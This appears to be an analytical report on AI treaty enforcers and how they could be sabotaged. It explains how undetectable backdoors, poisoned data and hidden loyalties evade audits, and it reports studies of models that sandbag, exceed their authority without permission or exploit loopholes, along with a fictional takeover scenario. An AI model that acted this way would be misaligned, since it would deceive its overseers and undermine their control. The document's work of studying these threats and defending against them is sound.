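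"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who can only query it cannot feasibly find any input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of the internet already relies on.

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one input in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) contains the trigger, someone who tried a billion random inputs every second for a year would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one.

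Reading the model's weights may not help either. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the complete model and all the training data. The proof assumes certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The supplier can plant the backdoor while following the agreed training method on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers that training uses.

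These models are far simpler than a modern language model. The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that an intelligence agency could plant one in a large system while a rival's engineers watched. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) made a stronger claim about deeper networks, that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

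A state that takes part in training is much better placed to guard against a hidden loyalty than one that only tests the result, because it can help choose the random numbers used in training. Suppose each state writes a digit from 0 to 9 and seals it in an envelope. They then open both envelopes, add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 5 give 2. If either state picked its digit at random, the result is random whatever the other did. Real training would need far more numbers, and cryptography would replace the envelopes.

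The states would also need a proof, which is slow to produce, that the computers had carried out the training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this solves the problem only if the supplier contributes nothing but computing power. If A's experts also design the training method, B has to judge whether the design is honest, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how B could do that.

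Even with the method and random numbers fixed, a saboteur could still tamper with the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that defenders could learn to recognise the trigger if a backdoor enters only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn it too.

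Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models could learn the trigger, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the trigger was too hard to learn, the backdoor did not work, and the attacker and defender both did no better than chance.

But B would need examples of A's trigger, and might not have any until A had used the backdoor. The result also does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs tailored to a secret key.

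### Finding a hidden loyalty

Researchers have tested auditors by giving them models with planted aims. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to each model and sometimes had an extra tool. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

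| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Running several audits would therefore help less than it seems, because they might all miss the same well-hidden loyalty. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a government could use a stronger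 one.

A treaty partner would at least know which loyalty to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much that helps. They trained three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to take violent or otherwise harmful action on behalf of one politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger the behaviour and otherwise behaved normally.

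The auditors, who could only query the models, tried five fixed techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or starting the model's answer for it. None found the loyalty when the auditors did not know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the name, the best result for these three models was 17 per cent, from direct questioning. Each figure is based on only 30 responses. Lamerton and Roger expect that methods that examine a model's internal activity might do better.

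Full access to the models did not guarantee that auditors would succeed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide their abilities on certain tests. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team gave them odd behaviors to confuse the auditors.

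A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. The red team had tried hard to mislead it, as a hostile intelligence service would.

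If an audit wrongly reports a planted loyalty in a joint enforcer, it also casts suspicion on the rival that helped to build it. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A planted a loyalty. B's audit detects a planted loyalty 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool did in AuditBench, and wrongly reports one in 20 per cent of clean models. The 20 per cent figure is invented, since every model in AuditBench had something to find. If the audit finds nothing, B's suspicion falls only to about 5.5 per cent. If it reports a loyalty, there is still about a 75 per cent chance that A is innocent.

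### Aims that nobody chose

An enforcer could go wrong even if neither state sabotaged it. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, so the enforcer might learn to give judgments that both governments liked rather than accurate ones. Audits that checked only for loyalty to the rival could miss this problem.

Auditors can find some bad aims. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two ordinary ones. They identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either ordinary model. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

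Audits of deployed models are less clear-cut. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and suspected there might be more. It also saw a risk that the model could tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in the tests less informative. Redwood Research argues more generally that success at finding planted aims is not strong evidence that an assessment would catch a particular misaligned model.

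Simulations by Anthropic suggest how an agent might exceed its authority. The company placed models in a fictional research project and studied whether they would secretly change the work instead of refusing to do it or raising a concern. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. If a treaty enforcer imposed sanctions without authority, disclosure would help the two governments learn what happened, but it might come too late to prevent a crisis.

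*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines a much worse failure. In one of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor that is supposed to keep the peace. Both governments welcome it, but it serves the aims of the AI systems that designed it and eventually kills almost everyone. The story illustrates the danger of relying on one AI system to vouch for another, though it is not evidence that such a failure would happen.

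### Equipment that rivals designed together

Arms control offers a better precedent than Crypto AG. Under the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check nuclear material from dismantled weapons. Inspectors wanted to know whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but the radiation measurements needed to check this could also reveal secrets about a warhead's design. The partners developed equipment that kept the measurements behind an "information barrier" and showed only a red or green light. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began a project in which they jointly designed a similar device.

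The host, which owns the warhead, fears that the device will record secret measurements or transmit them. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to show a green light whatever is in the container. The inspector wants to take the device apart afterward, but the host can't allow that because the device may still hold secrets.

Random selection among copies helps with this. The host and inspector build several identical devices. The inspector chooses one at random to measure the warhead and takes others away to dismantle. The host keeps the device that made the measurement, so the inspector examines only devices that never measured anything secret.

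Suppose there are ten copies, of which the inspector uses one and dismantles five, and suppose that dismantling always reveals tampering.

| Copies the host rigs | Chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and finds none | Chance that dismantling exposes the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The host does best by rigging a single copy, but even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. The method deters cheating without anyone having to inspect the device that is put into use.

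A and B could use the method for the enforcer's computers and sensors, but it would not work for the model, because any backdoor would be in every copy of the weights. The states could instead train ten different enforcers and choose one at random, but they would still have to take the others apart and recognise any tampering. That is possible with a device as simple as a radiation detector with two lights, but not with a large neural network. Even with simple devices, neither project led to a treaty under which states used the equipment to check real warheads.

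*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes another precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only agreed sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can also supply its own aircraft.

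Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival helping to develop verification tools for AI could insert a backdoor to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws. This approach would suit the software around an enforcer, such as the program that checks signatures on its orders. Publishing the enforcer's weights would be riskier, because either state could then practise fooling it in private, as the attackers of the Go programs did.

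### Training the enforcer together

A and B could agree on a dataset, inspect all of it and train the enforcer from scratch, using random numbers that neither controlled. Starting from an existing American or Chinese model would be much cheaper, but the enforcer would inherit whatever that model's developer had put in it.

The dataset would probably be too large for people to read in full. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the dataset had a billion documents and experts read 100,000 chosen at random, they would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

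An AI system could read all of the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 conversations from their training data for signs of trouble. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. This worked better than questioning the finished model, but the poisoned conversations encouraged violence, which is fairly easy to notice. Thousands of slightly generous readings of A's treaty obligations would be harder to spot. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to craft data that evades screening entirely.

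A broad loyalty may leave more evidence in the training data than a simple backdoor. In one set of experiments, a backdoor set off by one fixed phrase needed fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations. Screening the data might therefore be more useful against loyalties, and controlling the random numbers and weights against backdoors.

The states could also try to remove a flaw without finding it. In the sandbagging study, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. Identifying those models was harder, because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. But the auditors knew which tests to train on and what the right answers were. Rival states might not agree on the right answer to a treaty dispute, and they would not know which future dispute the saboteur had targeted.

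*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor. The defense depends on the correct answers having a particular mathematical structure, and there is no obvious reason to expect judgments about treaty compliance to have it.

The earlier work on undetectable backdoors covers two simpler remedies. A little further training is unreliable because some of the backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. If A's engineers were the saboteurs, they could plan around the noise, because they would have helped design the defence and would know how much to expect.

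### Separately built enforcers

Each state could instead build its own enforcer, and the treaty could require both enforcers to agree before imposing any penalty. Suppose A has secretly biased its enforcer in A's favour, while B's is honest.

| Rule for imposing a penalty | A breaks the treaty | A's enforcer falsely accuses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both enforcers must agree | A escapes | B is safe |
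| One enforcer is enough | A pays the penalty | B pays an undeserved penalty |
| Two of three must agree | The third enforcer decides | The third enforcer decides |

If both enforcers must agree to punish a state, each state is safe from its rival's sabotage but can also veto its own punishment, like a permanent member of the Security Council. If either enforcer can act alone, a violator cannot block its own punishment, but a biased enforcer can punish an innocent state. Neither rule reliably guarantees A its 0.4 of tomorrow's prize while also protecting B from a false charge.

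With three enforcers, the states would need a builder that both trusted, and A would have a strong reason to infiltrate it. Separate systems might also share weaknesses, as some Go programs did, especially if their builders used similar data and methods. Two enforcers with aims of their own might cooperate against both governments.

Separate enforcers would still help detect errors. If they disagreed about a case, the governments could investigate before anyone imposed a penalty. This would work better for a slow dispute over inspections than for an attack in progress.

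### Weights in joint custody

After training, A and B could encrypt the weights and split the key so that neither could use the model alone. In a simple version, the key is the sum of two large random numbers, and each state holds one, from which it can learn nothing about the key. The model would run only in a guarded facility, after both states had entered their numbers. Attestation would confirm that nobody had replaced the model.

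Joint custody would stop either state from altering the enforcer after training. It would also stop either state from taking a copy home to search for inputs that fool it, as long as nobody copied the weights during training. The states would therefore need to guard the training as closely as the finished model.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common purpose, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to tell whether anyone is misusing them. That information would help A and B confirm who had used the facility and for what, but not predict how the model would behave in a crisis it had never faced.

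Custody also cannot remove a flaw that was already present when the states locked the weights away. It could make the flaw harder to repair, because both states would have to consent to any change. If A had planted a backdoor, it could refuse any update that might remove the backdoor and say that it suspected B of tampering. The enforcer also needs both numbers to start, so either state could disable it at the next restart by withholding its own.

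## Can treaty language be turned into rules that a machine applies?

Even an enforcer that nobody had tampered with would have to work out what the treaty requires. This difficulty is easy to miss in the worked example, because A's guarantee is a number, 0.4. If tomorrow's prize were a disputed province, 0.4 could mean two-fifths of its land, its population or its oil revenue. The negotiators might have disagreed about which to use and left the question open so that both governments would sign.

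Diplomats call deliberately vague treaty language "constructive ambiguity", a term most writers credit to Henry Kissinger. A machine can't apply a vague clause until somebody has decided what it means, which governments can put off doing for decades.

### The missing "the"

UN Security Council Resolution 242 is the best-known example. In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the Golan Heights and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. That November the Council voted unanimously for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories", so Israel and its supporters have argued that Israel could keep some of the land. The equally authentic French text has "des territoires occupés", which translates most naturally as "from the occupied territories" and suggests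 all of them.

The diplomats knew what they were leaving out. George Brown, then Britain's foreign secretary, later wrote that the resolution could not have passed with either word in it. McHugo, in *Resolution 242* (2002), quotes the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, telling the Council that every omission from the text was deliberate. Syria's delegate objects in the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967), that the draft has no time limit and no method for ensuring withdrawal.

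To write software that would detect a violation of 242 and impose sanctions, a programmer would have needed a list of the places Israel had to leave, a line on the map for each and a deadline. The programmer would also have had to decide whether the settlers on the Golan were "armed forces", and to specify an order of events, because the same paragraph called for an end to the state of war. Eugene Rostow, a senior American official, told the Soviet ambassador in 1968 that the two sides had to agree on borders before Israel withdrew.

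The United States would probably not have supported a list of every captured area, and the Soviet Union would probably not have supported one that left any out. Either country could veto the resolution. Governments proposed clearer texts in the General Assembly that summer. EBSCO describes two drafts that did not pass, one that would have sent Israeli forces back to their positions before 5 June and another that specified "all the territories occupied".

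It is hard to say whether the vague wording helped in the long run. Later negotiators used Resolution 242 as their starting point, and Israel signed peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994. The treaty with Egypt, under which Israel left the whole of Sinai, settled what 242 had left open. It included maps and a three-year timetable, and a machine could have applied much of it.

Israel and Syria negotiated over the Golan in the 1990s but failed to agree, mainly because of a dispute over about 25 square kilometres. Nabil Shaath, the Palestinian foreign minister, complained that Israel had used UN Security Council Resolution 242 to procrastinate. According to Kissinger, Jordan accepted the resolution after the American ambassador promised to work for the return of the West Bank with minor border changes. Jordan therefore had reason to think it had accepted something quite different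 from what Israel had accepted.

Nobody can know whether clearer wording would have brought peace sooner or prevented any resolution. The wording was the same for Egypt and Syria, so it can't by itself explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed. But it gave Egypt and Israel time to bargain, which an automatic enforcer would have cut short by applying one reading in 1967.

### Writing the treaty as code

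Some laws already translate well into code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code in which programs follow the law clause by clause. This is easier for tax law because much of it is already arithmetic.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a harder case, the rules on tachographs, which record how vehicles are driven and when drivers rest. Computers enforce the rules automatically, but the regulation is often unclear, so programmers end up deciding what is legal. One possible remedy is to make the program itself the official law, but if states did that with a treaty, any bug in the program would become part of the treaty.

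Even a rule with a number in it, such as a speed limit, leaves many decisions to the programmer. In a 2013 experiment, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed during a commute, along with the speed limits, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. They asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, and they gave a third group a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed.

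The number of tickets ranged from none to as many as there were sensor readings above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. One choice the programmers faced was whether to treat a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence or many, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

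A short invented trip shows how much such choices matter. The limit is 50 km/h, and the sensor records speeds of 48, 52, 53, 49, 61, 62, 60, 50, 51 and 48 km/h.

| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| For every reading above 50 | 6 |
| For every unbroken run of readings above 50 | 3 |
| For every unbroken run of readings above 55 | 1 |
| For every unbroken run of readings above 65 | 0 |

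A treaty that capped missile launchers at 500 would raise the same question of how to count breaches. If a state had 501 launchers for 30 days, a program that checked daily could count 30 breaches, while another counted one. If each breach carried a fixed penalty, the first program would impose 30 times the total penalty of the second.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a backdoor exempting herself.

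The experiment's programmers had no legal training and worked alone. Treaty negotiators could instead settle these details together and test the code on imaginary cases before signing, but doing so would force them to confront every disagreement that vague wording might have let them postpone.

### Having a language model interpret the text

States could instead leave the treaty in ordinary language and have a language model interpret it. Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for interpreting treaties. These rules are also customary law, so they bind even states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States. Resolution 242 is not a treaty, but lawyers often use the same rules to interpret it.

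Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and related agreements. The interpreter must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice concerning the treaty, and any relevant international law that applies between them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails.

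McHugo argues that Israel has no right to choose land to keep, because the preamble to Resolution 242 emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". He compares the withdrawal clause to a rule that dogs must be on a lead near ponds in a park, which nobody would take to exempt some of the ponds. Ruth Lapidoth, who defends the Israeli reading, argues that the resolution's phrase "secure and recognized boundaries" would be meaningless if Israel had to withdraw from all the territory.

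Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the drafting history to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it unclear or leads to an absurd result. The Council did not adopt drafts that specified all the territories, which supports the Israeli reading. But a State Department study for President Carter found that total withdrawal had wide support in the Council, and that the United States had told Arab states it expected only insubstantial border changes.

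Under Article 33, texts in different languages count equally unless the parties agreed that one would prevail. If the other rules can't resolve a difference in meaning, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. This favours full withdrawal, since it is easier to read the French meaning into the English text than to read "some territories" into the French. Defenders of the Israeli reading answer that the delegates negotiated in English.

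Lawyers have used these rules to reach opposite conclusions, partly because the rules list what to consider but not how much weight to give each factor. Even if a language model followed every step, the rules could still allow more than one conclusion.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest ways to narrow that choice. The parties could agree on special meanings for terms with no settled definition, such as "self-replication" by an AI system. They could keep official digital records of the negotiations and of how each state later applied the treaty. They could also direct agents to use other agents' past interpretations as a guide, so that their readings converge.

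A state's own agent would still face a conflict of loyalty. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a clause, while a government's lawyer often looks for a defensible one that suits the client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy an agent that disregarded the state's interests. Two states' agents might therefore follow different versions of the same treaty, which the parties could tolerate only if the differences were minor. An enforcer that the states built jointly would have to look for the best reading, as a neutral judge does.

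### How well models read law

Language models can write good legal arguments. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary case before an international court. Judges gave the submissions average to superior marks overall but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

A good argument from a model may not show how the model reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. When the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they found that the models had drawn on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of what governments had done.

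An enforcer also has to be consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 500 hard questions from real cases about which of two parties should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed the winner when asked exactly the same question again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations were also unstable when researchers reworded a question but kept its literal content as constant as possible.

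Glass's experiment with plain-English strategies was more encouraging because the three models that acted as judge almost always agreed. But those strategies were much shorter than a treaty, and no government had tried to influence the judge. Developers have replaced the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, so their results don't measure how a candidate enforcer would perform, but they are still a reason to test one.

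Running the model several times and taking the majority answer would reduce random variation but could make the wording matter more. Suppose a model rules for state A in 80 per cent of runs on one wording and 30 per cent on another. If the runs are independent and the states take the majority of 11, A wins about 99 per cent of the time on the first wording and 8 per cent on the second, so whoever words the question practically decides the case.

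The states could instead test several wordings from each side in each of the treaty's authentic languages. If the answer changed with the wording or the language, they would have good evidence that the clause was ambiguous and that people should decide it.

Governments might also try to influence the text the model uses. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. Because Article 31 makes the parties' later practice relevant, a state could flood the web with false accounts of how the parties had applied a clause. Restricting the enforcer to authenticated records would help, though it would not remove propaganda already in its training data.

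### Looking for loopholes

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models by giving them a goal and then an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. Some scenarios depended on what a listener infers from a word such as "some" when the speaker could have said "all", which is close to the dispute over Resolution 242. Closed models and the stronger open ones could identify the ambiguity and use it to serve their goal. They explicitly mentioned both the ambiguity and the conflict in their reasoning.

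Suppose a treaty limits data centres to 10 megawatts each, and state B builds twenty 9-megawatt centres next to one another. A program that checks each centre individually would find no breach. A model that considered the treaty's purpose might treat them as one 180-megawatt site, but it might also combine two centres 50 kilometres apart that B had honestly thought were separate. Literal enforcement is easier to predict than enforcement by purpose, but also easier to evade.

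A treaty-following agent could evade the treaty's purpose without lying. If B divided a forbidden project among many agents, each might recognise that the whole project was illegal but conclude that its own part was permitted. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend that the treaty state its aims clearly, because agents could more easily work around a text that contained only specific limits.

The same skill could help negotiators search a draft for loopholes before they sign it. This would work best if both sides had equally capable models. If only A's model found a flaw, A might keep quiet and exploit it later.

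### Who would have the last word

If the AI enforcer's reading of a treaty were final, it could settle thousands of questions a day, but a government that lost would have nowhere to appeal. Maas and Olasunkanmi want independent human experts to have final authority. They suggest a tribunal that would rule on real disputes and, in advance, on hypothetical ones, giving the AI agents a growing set of decisions to follow.

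Egypt and Israel had a detailed treaty but still needed a tribunal to settle where old border markers had stood near the resort of Taba. In 1988 arbitrators awarded the area to Egypt, and Israel handed it over the following year. States can also turn against a tribunal they created, as happened at the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body heavily influenced how trade rules were interpreted, although member states had formally reserved a role in interpretation for their own representatives. The United States objected to its rulings and blocked new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals.

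The parties could also decide for themselves what a disputed clause means, since Article 31 already gives weight to any later agreement between them on its meaning. Like an amendment, such an agreement would require both parties' consent. Once B was stronger, it could refuse to agree that A's 0.4 included the oil revenue, leaving A in the position the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

Any arrangement with human judges would need a rule for how the enforcer treats disputed acts in the months before the judges ruled. If the enforcer allowed these acts, B would gain by inventing doubts. If it blocked them, A could stop B's lawful activities simply by objecting. The treaty could allow reversible acts, such as opening a factory, and block irreversible ones, such as demolishing a dam.

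### Clauses that suit a machine

Counts, locations and ceilings are the easiest terms to automate, if the parties agree on how to count. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The rule was inaccurate, but both sides could apply it and get the same answer. An enforcer could likewise apply a map of where troops may not go, or a limit on the power a data centre may draw.

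Clauses about intent are much harder to turn into rules that a machine can apply. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a state to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as developing vaccines, but only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. The same freezer could be legal or illegal depending on what its owner plans to do with the contents. Negotiators could replace that test with a limit on the volume of the tanks in which laboratories grow microbes, but a large vaccine factory might then break the rule while a small weapons laboratory complied.

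Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit. Under the laws of war, a commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program could apply a fixed ratio, but governments have never agreed on one. A language model could weigh harm against advantage in words, but its answer would depend on values that the parties might not share.

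Good faith is even harder to turn into rules, because it concerns how a state behaves across the whole treaty. A state could delay every inspection, always with a plausible excuse and within the time allowed. A machine could record the delays and show that they were longer at some sites. A person would still have to judge whether the state was hiding weapons, protecting unrelated secrets or simply badly organised.

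## How often would an automated enforcer be wrong or deceived?

An enforcer that applies a clear rule correctly will still punish an innocent state if its evidence is wrong. How often this would happen depends partly on its sensors and partly on how rare breaches are.

Suppose 1 per cent of years contain a breach. The enforcer detects 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. In 1,000 years, it would detect nine of the ten breaches and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real.

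| Arrangement | Breaches detected | False alarms in years without a breach | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| One much better sensor | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Two ordinary sensors, and both must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |
| Two ordinary sensors, and either is enough | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both must agree, but a forger fools both in one year in 20 | 81% | 5.2% | 14% |

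Requiring two sensors to agree removes most false alarms but causes the system to miss about one breach in five. These estimates hold only if the sensors fail independently. Two cameras in the same fog do not fail independently, and a forger can make even very different sensors fail together.

An annual false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be hard to demonstrate, because it means an average of one false alarm in 1,000 years. Engineers could simulate those years, but the simulations would include only the errors they had thought of. The rate would also have to cover the whole treaty. If each of 50 clauses had a separate sensor with a 0.1 per cent rate, the enforcer would raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of years.

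An enforcer can be useful even if it often raises false alarms. In the earlier two-period example, state B could gain 0.2 by breaking its promise to state A, and the deal was worth 0.1 more to B than war. Suppose that an alarm brings B a penalty P. With 90 per cent detection and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, B complies if (0.90 − 0.05)P is at least 0.2, so P must be at least about 0.24. At that penalty, a compliant B would lose only about 0.01 on average to false alarms. If the penalty were above 2, which is the value of everything the two states are dividing, the average loss would exceed 0.1 and B would do better to go to war than to sign. An enforcer that imposes fines or trade sanctions can therefore be useful despite quite a lot of error, but one whose penalty leaves a state defenceless must be much more accurate.

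### Alarms about missiles

Nuclear early-warning systems have long raised automated alarms about rivals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that the American system prompted duty officers to hold 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms, none of them caused by an attack, led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders.

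One of the four alarms came from real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired in a training exercise. Another came from a radar that mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later said he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

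The other two alarms came from inside the warning system. On 9 November 1979, test software put a simulated Soviet attack on the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as unmistakably that of an all-out attack. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, records that officers receiving data directly from the sensors noticed the mismatch within a minute, and that a conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard.

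At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Screens there and at the Pentagon later showed 2,020 land-based missiles, then 200 from submarines, then 220 that had supposedly landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

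Hart and Goldwater report that staff at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no launches, and the missile counts followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. Investigators traced the fault to a chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message reporting zero missiles, to check that the lines worked, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

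The computer that analysed the sensor data had made no mistake, and NORAD could not see the messages it was sending out. A treaty enforcer could fail in the same way. Attestation might show that the agreed model was running, and the model might correctly find no breach, but faulty equipment transmitting the result could still send out an order for sanctions.

According to the Robert Gates memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles and then got another reporting 2,200. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates this to the November alarm, though the hour better fits the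 June alarm.

### Did people make the difference?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked, because people evaluated the bad data correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is more critical of the human response. Operators could see that the sensors had detected nothing, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning recurred and bomber crews started their engines again. The article suggests that a polished assessment from an AI system would be harder to doubt, because the people an operator called for advice might not know how the system had reached it.

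The two judgments are compatible because officers with poor evidence took only steps they could undo. In 1985, after repairs, Congress's auditor, GAO, found that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, during what *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) calls a period of high political tension. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

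The protocol told Stanislav Petrov to rely on the computer, which had passed the alert through 28 or 29 levels of checks. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that the strength of the alert made him suspicious. He reported a malfunction, but to be sure he had to wait about 23 minutes, until the missiles would have landed. He could not have launched anything himself, and at least three higher command centres would have reviewed the alarm, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far.

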